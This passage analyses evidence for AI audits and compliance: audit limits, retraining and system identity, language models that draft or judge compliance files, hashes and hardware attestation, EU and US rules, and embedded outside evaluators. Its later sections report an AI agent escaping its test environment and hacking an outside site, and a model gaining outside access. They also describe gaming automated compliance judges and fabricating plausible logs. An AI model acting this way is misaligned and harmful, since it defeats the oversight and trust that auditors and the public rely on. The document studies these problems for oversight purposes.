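They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. These prices are for very large companies. A small provider of recruitment software could not pay them, but the reasoning applies to it too. Readers of an audit report should know that even a level 2 auditor assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

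The rules on audits do little to make auditors disclose such limits. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that Article 43 of the AI Act and the certification standard ISO/IEC 42006 specify who may conduct an assessment but not how strong its evidence must be. It proposes that auditors report a grade for their evidence, and that a preserved record should not count as evidence if someone could still alter it. This rule is demanding because many companies keep their test reports in folders that the testers can edit.

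*Audit Cards* (2025) offers a simpler remedy, a checklist of what to publish alongside an evaluation. It covers the number of auditors, the documents and system access they had, the time they spent and any earlier payments from the company. A reader could then tell a three-day review of documents from a three-month audit, even if both stated the same conclusion.

### When the system changes

By the time the auditor delivers the report, the company may have changed the system again. The law requires no new conformity assessment for the next June retraining if the original file planned for it. But the retraining will produce a new model, and the tests of version 2 did not measure that model's ratio. The conformity assessment can therefore remain valid after the test evidence behind it is out of date.

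The Act's recitals give a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment. But if every applicant still gets the same score after the change, most of the old test results are still good evidence about the ranking.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, approaches the question through the philosophy of artefacts, which asks when a repaired or altered object is still the same object. On this account, an AI system remains the same over time only if three things do:

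1. its technical function, meaning what its designers built it to do
2. its trustworthiness profile, a documented set of commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness
3. its trustworthiness level, a combined score for how well it keeps those commitments

One of Ferrario's examples is a system that sorts patients in a hospital emergency department into high and low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds rules to reduce unfairness between age groups and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is the same system, while many clinicians think it needs a new assessment. Under Ferrario's criteria, the clinicians are probably right. The new rules and explanations alter the profile, and the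 retraining probably reflects a fall in the level, so the system counts as a new one unless the original documents provided for all of these changes.

The profile is useful to auditors because it directs attention to what the provider promised rather than whether the product has kept its name. The combined score is more doubtful. Ferrario argues that tracking every commitment separately would set off too many alarms, and proposes a few broad levels, so that small fluctuations make no difference and a temporary decline in one respect may be tolerable if the others remain satisfactory. But suppose version 3 is much more accurate than version 2 but has a ratio of 0.76, so the system now fails a requirement. The combined score might not change. Ferrario would have providers declare and justify their weightings, which would help an auditor challenge them. It would be safer to allow small fluctuations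 within each requirement and never let a gain in one make up for a failure in another.

The auditor can ask what each piece of evidence depends on. If a change affects any of those things, that evidence is no longer valid.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence that lapses |
|---|---|---|
| New colours in the user interface | All results on scores and rankings | Tests of how recruiters read the screen |
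| An employer doubles the length of the shortlist | Individual scores, and the ratio among the first ten names | The ratio for the whole shortlist |
| The supplier updates its language model | Origin of the 80,000 applications, reasons for the 0.80 minimum | Results that depend on facts extracted from CVs, including both ratios |
| The company retrains its own model | Reasons for the minimum, tests of the supplier's model | Hash and all test results for the ranking |
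| An employer uses the system for office jobs | Hash, training records | Evidence that the test applicants resemble the real ones |

Several of these changes don't alter the recruitment company's model, so its hash stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and list changed filters and data sources among its causes.

A lapsed result doesn't always require a full new test. After the supplier's update, the company can run the old and new systems on the same 10,000 applications and count how many applicants get a different result. If 20 do, the worst case is that all of them are women who have dropped off the shortlist, leaving 1,080 women and 1,250 men. The ratio would then be 0.86, with an interval starting just above 0.80, so the system would still meet the company's criterion. The company can do this check even if it has had to delete the record of which applicants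 are women. If 40 results had changed, the worst case would put the lower end of the interval at 0.79, and the company would need a full new test.

This shortcut works only if the old applications still resemble the new ones. It is unlikely to help after retraining, which may change hundreds of results.

The same problem arises between customers, because an auditor's test result at one employer may not hold at another that uses different settings. Ferrario argues that the Act has no criterion for when two high-risk systems in use at the same time count as the same, at least for those on its list of sensitive uses. With Ferrario's checklist for such cases, auditors record which tests and documents carry over, for how long, and what would prompt another look. The checklist isn't meant for successive versions, but these entries would suit them just as well.

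An audit report should therefore state when it expires. *Audit Cards* asks auditors to list the changes that would make their results obsolete, and Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For version 2, the list would include retraining, a supplier update and a change in shortlist length. Findings about management usually last longer, because a company changes its approval process less often than its models. The internal audit paper suggests yearly audits as a baseline for high-risk areas, and more frequent ones where the technology changes fastest. Too many audits would take developers away from the work being audited.

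### What trials and interviews found

Most of this sequence comes from older kinds of auditing, and there is little evidence about how well it works for AI. In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published SMACTR (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection), an influential early framework for internal auditors, who would record design decisions and link them to possible harms before release. Benbouzid and colleagues later questioned whether such an audit can show that a system is ethical when the organisation defines the ethical principles itself. They wanted a procedure that would also suit external auditors and every stage of the lifecycle.

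They tried their procedure in two pilots with members of an industry and research consortium. The first system recommends settings for a safety component that engineers previously calibrated entirely by hand. It ranks the possible settings, and an engineer picks one. The system was close to release, and the auditors could no longer get the actual data and all the models from its development.

The auditors still found a significant gap, because the system did not log which setting the engineers chose. Nobody could tell whether the engineers were using their own judgment or always taking the top recommendation. The auditors proposed logging the choices and having other engineers check them afterwards, or shuffling the list in a trial to see whether people still picked the first entry. They also asked the developers to document what level of performance would be acceptable in different circumstances.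 The recruitment company could also shuffle its list to find out whether recruiters really stop after ten names.

The second system was the vision module of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with tasks such as rehabilitation exercises. It monitors the patient's face and stops the exercise if it detects pain. The audit took place too early, because the project had not yet produced enough records about its data and models. It mainly produced a list of what to document and a demand that the team show how its recordings of faces and bodies comply with data protection law.

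Benbouzid and colleagues concluded that auditors should start early and repeat their checks often, because failures become harder to trace to their causes as development goes on. They also admitted that their method relies heavily on the audited organisation's own specifications, so auditors may miss problems that the developers never thought of. The pilots show that the procedure is workable, but not how many faults it misses, because nobody knew in advance what faults the systems had.

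Sewandono (2023), in *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed three people who audited AI at one of the four largest accountancy firms, in the Netherlands. Each had worked on only about three such audits. They had no fixed structure and drew their questions from many frameworks. They found it hard to combine these frameworks and decide which were relevant. Their clients mostly wanted an audit to reassure stakeholders and protect their reputation, and a client with that motive may be satisfied with a narrow scope. The sample is tiny, and the interviews took place before the AI Act became law.

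Sewandono merged 14 frameworks into one and tried it on a crowd-monitoring system in Amsterdam, asking 20 people at the site which topics mattered to them. The trial produced a list of audit questions and went no further. The city wanted some control over which findings Sewandono published, and Sewandono preferred to work without the city's cooperation.

More recent work has not filled the gap. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on audits of whole AI systems rather than single components. More than 66% of the audits it found were concepts or proposals, and over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be. Most of the audits lacked an independent external auditor, and the review concludes that they resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

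*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) looked at what happens after an audit, by having four e-commerce practitioners work through audit records and describe what further evidence they would need before acting on a finding. This is worth studying because a finding doesn't help if the developers can't tell what to fix. But neither work measures how often auditors reach the right conclusion, so an employer who receives a favourable report on version 2 has no reliable figure for how often such reports are wrong.

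## Evidence that machines write, structure or check

The recruitment company could automate much of its paperwork. A language model could draft the technical file from the developers' notes, and the training program could log each run automatically. The company could keep its test results in a format that a regulator's software can read. It could also sign the log so that later changes would be detectable.

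Automated documentation varies in its value as evidence. A machine-written draft is only as reliable as the notes it is based on. An automatic log is made at the time of the events it records, although a developer with access to its folder may be able to edit it. A common format makes figures easier to find and a signature preserves them, but neither ensures that they are correct.

### Records from the training program

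*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* proposes replacing six-month-old reports with records that the training program produces as it runs. It adapts the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which NIST developed for cybersecurity. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires OSCAL.

In OSCAL, a requirement is a set of named fields instead of a paragraph. The adaptation adds 16 fields for AI, including the metric, the threshold, the risk the check addresses and the reason for the threshold. The recruitment company could enter the ratio of shortlisting rates as the metric and 0.80 as the threshold. It could justify the threshold by citing the four-fifths rule, a US guideline from 1978 that also appears in the paper's example.

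The software has three layers:

1. **Policy.** A compliance officer writes the checks in an OSCAL file, which the company stores with the model's code so that every change leaves a trace. Some checks apply to the data before training and others to the finished model.
2. **Evidence.** While the program runs, seven probes record what it does. They note which functions the code calls, for example, and calculate hashes of the data and the model.
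3. **Enforcement.** The software calculates each metric and compares it with the threshold. Depending on the setting, a failure leads to a log entry, a warning or a halt in training. It also creates an entry in the list of risks and an open task.

The first trial used a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants.

| Check | Result | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between the two outcomes in the data | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
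| Ratio between women and men in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Ratio between age groups in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Difference between women and men in the model's results | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The developers had reweighted the data for gender, using the same formula as the recruitment company, but not for age. The failed check went into the results without anyone deciding to report it, which is the main advantage of automatic capture. An auditor could still ask why age had a looser threshold than gender.

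The trial also shows how a structured record can mislead. The paper's list of results gives the ratio between women and men as 0.818, but its text gives rates of 35.16% and 27.68%, and a ratio of 0.787. Only the first ratio passes the four-fifths rule. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so somebody still has to check what the software counted.

In the second trial, the software ran on a model that marks 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The developers had downloaded the finished model, so the probes could record its hash and the software around it but nothing about its training. The recruitment company would face the same limit with its supplier's language model. The checks produced 37 results across age and gender groups. The paper doesn't report the scores, so the trial is evidence that the method works with a different kind of model, but not that the model performs well.

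The paper's lead author founded the company that maintains the software. Neither trial tested whether auditors reach better conclusions with these records. The developers also store the records in a folder on their side. Someone who wanted to hide a bad run could delete its records, or train the model without the probes until the results looked good.

### Documents that a model drafts

Language models can also write the documents. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Agile V*, describe a method in which AI agents write the requirements, code, tests and compliance documents, and a person approves the work at two points. They tried it on one project, a program of about 500 lines for testing electronic equipment. The agents produced six types of document, including a risk register, a table linking requirements to tests, and a record of the reasons for decisions. The engineer typed six prompts in each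 of two rounds of work.

The method gives the agent that writes the tests only the requirements, not the code, so the agent can't fit the tests to what the code does. This separation is worth copying. In the second round, the checks found ten faults, six of them major.

But the method's inventors judged the project themselves, no outside auditor has validated the claim that the documents fit ISO's quality standard, and the product was ordinary software with no trained model. The case is better evidence about price, with computing for the first round costing $4.38. At list prices, several newer models would have cost between $0.18 and $3.13.

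Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying software compliance*, turned Annex IV and related articles from an earlier draft of the EU AI Act into a checklist of 65 questions. They then used IBM tutorials to draft documentation for two prototypes, one that approves credit and one that predicts medical costs. About half of the required information was missing.

Three tools then checked the draft for gaps. ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 read it and scored how well it answered each question. The third tool, DoXpert, finds the paragraphs most relevant to a question, then has ChatGPT 4 answer from those paragraphs alone or reply that it cannot answer. Sovrano and colleagues filled the gaps that DoXpert found and ran DoXpert again. Three legal experts then answered the same 65 questions about the finished files. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the medical system first and the credit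 system second.

| Method | Correct answers on the drafts | Agreement with most experts on the finished files |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 48%, 51% | 83%, 91% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 69%, 71% | 48%, 54% |
| DoXpert | 82%, 83% | 85%, 97% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 46%, 51% | 82%, 94% |

DoXpert was clearly useful on the drafts. On the finished files, it beat always answering "yes" by only two questions out of 65 for each system. The published figures imply that most experts found 16 gaps across the two files and that DoXpert caught five of them. This comparison is a little unfair to DoXpert, because Sovrano and colleagues had already used it to remove the gaps it could detect. The experts also disagreed with each other on 22% of the questions about the credit system and 32% of those about the medical one. Both versions of ChatGPT date from 2023, so current models would probably do better.

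The main problem is that the gaps were closed by adding text, and a better model would not solve it. DoXpert found no assessment of human oversight in the credit file, so Sovrano and colleagues added paragraphs describing several layers of oversight. The files grew from about ten pages to about twenty. A tool that reads only the file can't check whether the system has the oversight described. The recruitment company could close a cybersecurity gap in the same way, by asking a language model for a paragraph about a defence that doesn't exist.

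### Models that judge compliance

The next step is to let a model decide whether a file describes a compliant system. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely models match human experts at this. A small language model wrote 120 excerpts from technical files for fictional systems across eight uses, including hiring. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the Act, such as Article 10 on data. The model was prompted to make a third of the systems compliant and to build a violation into each of the others.

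Six people with legal training rated how likely the excerpts were to comply, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Three of them scored each excerpt. Their agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. One excerpt, on the risk management of a credit-scoring system, received scores of 1, 5 and 5.

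Ten models then scored the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts' median score, with an agreement of 0.863 on a similar scale. Its score was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest model, o3 mini, reached 0.624. It scored 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower, which is dangerous in an assessor. Telling a model to be harsh can reduce such a bias, but when Marino and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, its other results got worse.

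The best result is impressive, and the models in the study are no longer the newest. But the benchmark tests only how well a model reads a description of a system. The experts were also asked to judge descriptions, and 111 of their 360 scores were a 5, the highest probability of compliance, although none of the systems existed. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can find out if a description is true, which an auditor of a real system also has to do.

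Marino and colleagues warn that developers could tailor their files to the model that assesses them. With access to the same model, the recruitment company could revise its file until the score was high enough, without changing the system. A regulator could make this harder by keeping its model and questions secret, but other providers would then struggle to learn what was wrong with their files.

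Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about the Act to eight AI assistants, five of them purpose-built, and found that the purpose-built ones did not always give better answers. Finck (2026), in *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law*, argues that the field still has no benchmark for doctrinal legal reasoning, the way lawyers interpret and apply legal texts. A model could match experts' scores on short excerpts and still reason badly about an unusual case.

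The tools that companies can already use are much simpler. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 of them. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Eight are questionnaires, and only three accept documentation. Most can classify a system's risk, but each of Articles 9 to 15 is covered by only four or five tools. In 48 reports from the questionnaires, on six scenarios that included CV screening, an average of 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may". One chatbot wrongly classed a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. A provider could try the same objection against a correct answer.

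Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are suitable only for early orientation and may create "a false sense of compliance". A printed result from one of these tools therefore belongs in the recruitment company's planning notes. It provides almost no evidence about the system beyond the answers the company typed in.

Tools that read a system's documentation may never examine the system itself. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) evaluates a tool that uses a system's documentation, but not its code, to work out which requirements apply. This is a reasonable way to list requirements, but if the documentation leaves out a function, the list may leave out the requirements for it.

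### Hashes, signed logs and attestation

Cryptography can reveal later changes to a record and tie the record to a particular system. The simplest tool is the hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. The recruitment company calculates the hash of its test report on 20 June and gives it to the auditor. In September, the auditor calculates it again. If the codes match, the report is exactly the same. If the company had kept the only copy of the hash, it could have changed the report and calculated a new hash.

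Software can also check hashes before a system starts. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that compares the hashes of the downloaded model files with a fixed list and does not load the model if they differ. The recruitment company could use such a check to stop an employer's server from loading version 1 by mistake.

A signed log protects a series of records. The program adds the hash of the previous entry to each new one and signs the result with a secret key. If a developer deletes a failed test, the next entry still contains the missing entry's hash, so the gap is visible. To hide it, the developer would have to rewrite and re-sign every later entry, which anyone with the key can do. The company should send the latest hash to an outsider every day, or publish it, so that it can't later remove failed tests from those entries without being detected.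 It could still run tests on a computer that doesn't write to the log.

Hardware attestation goes further, because it is evidence of what a computer did. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a processor that even the owner of the computer is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip measures the software loaded into this area and signs the measurement with a key that nobody can extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this for tests in which the provider wants to keep its model secret and the auditor wants to keep the test secret. For the recruitment system, the steps would be:

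1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the test applications.
2. The sealed area starts up and sends both sides a signed statement of the software it is running.
3. The company uploads its model and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted. Neither side sees the other's files.
4. The test runs inside the sealed area and produces a single result, such as a ratio of 0.88.
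5. The chip signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the applications. The statement goes into a public log.
6. When the system is in use, the employer's software can check that the model has the same hash as the one in the log.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small version of the language model Llama 3.1 and ran 500 prompts from each of three common tests. The prototype was slow and expensive because its sealed area ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run such models. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. The team expected a version for suitable GPUs to cost as little as five times the unprotected price.

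The technology has since improved. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, combined a protected processor with a protected GPU and measured an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but attestation now looks practical for a small model. *PAL\*M* also covers training and data preparation. Training programs often read a large dataset from disk in random order, which would change an ordinary hash, so the system uses a hash that stays the same whatever the order. The recruitment company could use the system to show that version 2 learned from a particular set of 80,000 applications without showing anyone the CVs.

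According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the protection available in April did not yet work across several GPUs at once, so it suited small, well-defined checks better than the training of the largest models. Attestation also depends on the supplier. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document a service that attests which model produced an answer, and that Google does not offer one for Gemini. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model and its instructions it has approved. If the recruitment company's supplier offers nothing similar, attestation will not cover the supplier's model.

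| Protection | What the auditor can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, with a copy held by an outsider | Nobody has changed the file since the outsider received the hash | Whether the file was true in the first place |
| Signed log, with its latest hash held by an outsider | Nobody has changed or removed the entries up to that point | Whether the entries are true, and whether other tests took place outside the log |
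| Hardware attestation | This program ran on this model and this data and gave this result | Whether the program measures the right thing, and whether the data resemble real applications |

All of this assumes that the chip is sound. Schnabl and colleagues point out that everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware from their guarantees. A provider that owns the computer has the best opportunity for such an attack, so an auditor might prefer to run the test in a data centre that the provider doesn't control.

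These methods also cannot make a test a good one. Even if the recruitment company obtained a perfect attestation for its check that the model never receives an applicant's name or sex, the model might still favour men. Attestation can confirm at most three of the four premises behind a test report. It cannot confirm the fourth, that the result is relevant to the requirement.

### When a plausible file costs almost nothing

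The experts who scored the fictional excerpts for Marino and colleagues also rated how realistic it was that a large European company might hand over such a document. The median rating was 4 out of 5, so these trained readers mostly found a cheap model's text about nonexistent systems believable.

This makes a well-written file weaker evidence of compliance, because the effort of writing one no longer discourages some providers with nothing to describe. Suppose that, when people had to write such files by hand, 80% of compliant providers and 30% of the others had a detailed one. By the odds calculation used earlier, finding one would have raised the probability of compliance from 60% to 80%. If anyone can now produce one in an afternoon, the shares might be 98% and 95%, and the probability would rise only to 61%. These figures are invented, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute.

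Language models can invent technical records too, such as a training log with plausible settings and a believable number of failed runs. Auditors can trust a record more when it links to something its writer can't easily make up, such as a model that gives the same 1,100 and 1,250 when the auditor repeats the test, a hash that an outsider received in June, or a chip's signature. Such records keep their value as text becomes easier to produce, so auditors should spend less time on the quality of the writing and more time checking these links.

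The file still needs prose to explain why the company chose 0.80 and why its lawyers rejected separate cut-off scores. No probe can record those reasons, and an auditor needs them to judge whether the test was the right one. The auditor can question the people who supposedly made the decision, who should be able to explain it without looking at the document.

Automation may well improve the evidence overall, because a probe removes much of the work that leads developers to skip documentation. A company with 12 employees could log every run and have a language model turn the log into a readable summary that links each figure to its source. Gap-finding tools could help the company notice a subject missing from its documentation before it pays a lawyer.

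If honest logging took almost no effort, a missing log would also be stronger evidence against a provider, because most compliant providers would keep one. A provider could also no longer reasonably blame a lack of time.

Which effect is stronger will depend largely on what auditors and regulators ask for. If they accept a polished file, a provider with a bad system can generate one with a language model, and honest providers will have little reason to pay for anything better. If they ask for the log, a copy of its latest hash held by an outsider, and a chance to repeat a few tests, automation helps honest providers more, because they already have something to record. The recruitment company could start with the cheapest measure, sending its auditor a hash of the test log every evening.

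## General-purpose models: published reports and outside assessors

The supplier of the recruitment company's language model couldn't write a technical file like its customer's. The recruitment company knows its system ranks applicants for a recruiter, and this purpose determines which risks it lists and whom it tests, and explains why 0.80 is the minimum. The supplier's other customers use the same model to write program code, summarise contracts or answer patients' questions. The AI Act calls such a model a general-purpose AI model.

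The supplier can't test every use either. To test whether the model extracts facts equally well from women's and men's CVs in 50 occupations and the EU's 24 official languages, with 10,000 CVs for each combination of occupation and language, it would need 12 million CVs to cover this one use.

Lawmakers ask developers of general-purpose models for a description that authorities and customers can consult, and leave each customer to test the model for its own use. They also ask developers of the most capable models to explain how they handle a few very severe risks, such as a model helping people build biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

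### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 for models they released before then. It requires a copyright policy and the following documents:

| Document | Readers | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI, section 1) | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, training method, design choices, origin and preparation of the data, methods for detecting bias, computing power, energy use |
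| Additional documentation for models with systemic risk (Annex XI, section 2) | The same | Evaluation methods, criteria and results; attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Information for customers (Annex XII) | Companies that build on the model | Tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements, type and origin of the data |
| Summary of the training content | The public | Main sources of the data, on an official template |

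Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write the documents for authorities and customers unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

Annex XI covers methods for detecting bias, but Annex XII does not. Article 53 still requires information that gives customers a good understanding of the model's limitations, so the recruitment company has grounds to ask its supplier about bias.

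The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its Model Documentation Form combines the two annexes and marks who should receive each item. Companies that sign the Code keep every version of the form for ten years and protect it from unintended changes, so that it can serve as evidence of compliance. But most entries are short descriptions that someone still has to verify.

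For models with systemic risk, the Code adds two documents. One is the Safety and Security Framework, in which a company sets out in advance how it will assess risks, which levels of risk it will accept and what it will do about risks above those levels. The company must also state in the framework who is responsible for the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance that the work is adequate.

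In the Model Report, the company applies the framework to one model and justifies releasing it. The company has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. An auditor can use these conditions to tell when the report is out of date. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time of release, while the public gets at most a summary.

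Signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard could do that, and the European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

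The office used its powers quickly. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for models with systemic risk. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than thirty providers and demanded documents as well as answers. Some concerned safety, and others copyright and transparency.

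OpenAI and Anthropic also received questions about two incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

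A company's answer to a formal request is better evidence than the same statement in a blog post, because the company risks a fine if the answer is misleading. But it is still the company's own statement. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) points out that the most demanding duties depend on such self-declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for example by checking how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

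Companies may have to defend their answers years later. Under a draft EU regulation, several investigative steps could restart the five-year limit on fines, with a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A provider that kept only the finished form, and not the test logs behind it, could then struggle to defend its answers, even if they were true.

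### Three American state laws

Three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws on frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The dates and deadlines below come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, for New York and California, and from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, for Illinois.

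| Law | Publication | Evidence for the authorities | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two | Similar to the other two | Every year, starting in 2028 |

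All three laws are mainly about publication. In California, the developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and describe the part outside evaluators played, but the developer doesn't have to publish the test data. The developer may also remove trade secrets and information that could endanger the public. If it does, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the complete text for five years, which gives an investigator two versions to compare.

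The Illinois audit could add much more if the auditors repeat some of the developer's tests as well as checking whether the developer followed its own framework.

### What disclosure leaves out

A developer usually publishes its test results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. In its August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that neither model covered reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement. It also says that it tested safety at the lowest reasoning settings, which most users get, and capabilities at the highest, to find their upper limit.

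The settings help a reader interpret the results. A good safety score at the lowest setting, for example, is only indirect evidence of how safe the model is at the highest. The statement about the threshold is a conclusion. To check it, an outsider would need the tasks, the model's answers, the scores and OpenAI's reason for choosing that threshold.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose, using 100 indicators. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Their average score was about 40, compared with 58 in 2024, although some of the indicators had changed in between. IBM came first with 95, Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 each.

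Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI no point for disclosing how it acquires data. The company's system card for two earlier models had mentioned public information, data from partners, and information from users and trainers. This list gives the broad sources, but not how much data came from each or how OpenAI collected it.

A company earns points for disclosing information, even if it is unfavourable, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. IBM's 95, for example, is no evidence that its models do less harm than OpenAI's. When a company scores low, though, outsiders have less information to check.

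### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, leaders of frontier companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see more than the public does and report their conclusions. The evaluators need expertise, and to be independent they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

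Anthropic gave this access, company equipment and desks to six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Access | What it may publish | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Its risk assessments | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
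| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, independently | Redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December; a few models and selected internal tests | One report, without results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Approve the staff, decide on further access and request redactions |
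| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Findings as the work progresses | Redact confidential information |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods, which let the company request a delay in publication. Neither company can keep its redactions secret. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

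The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an interview reveals that staff ignore a written procedure, and Apollo can't establish this independently, OpenAI could keep the finding out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo could then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

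### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR published its first results from this work on 5 November. Its staff had spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, partly before the company announced the new access, and done the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

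METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark gave an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the 95% interval understates the uncertainty.

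In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers without access to the private version couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

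METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had found that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's agreement that the risk was low is stronger evidence because METR has disagreed with Anthropic on other points.

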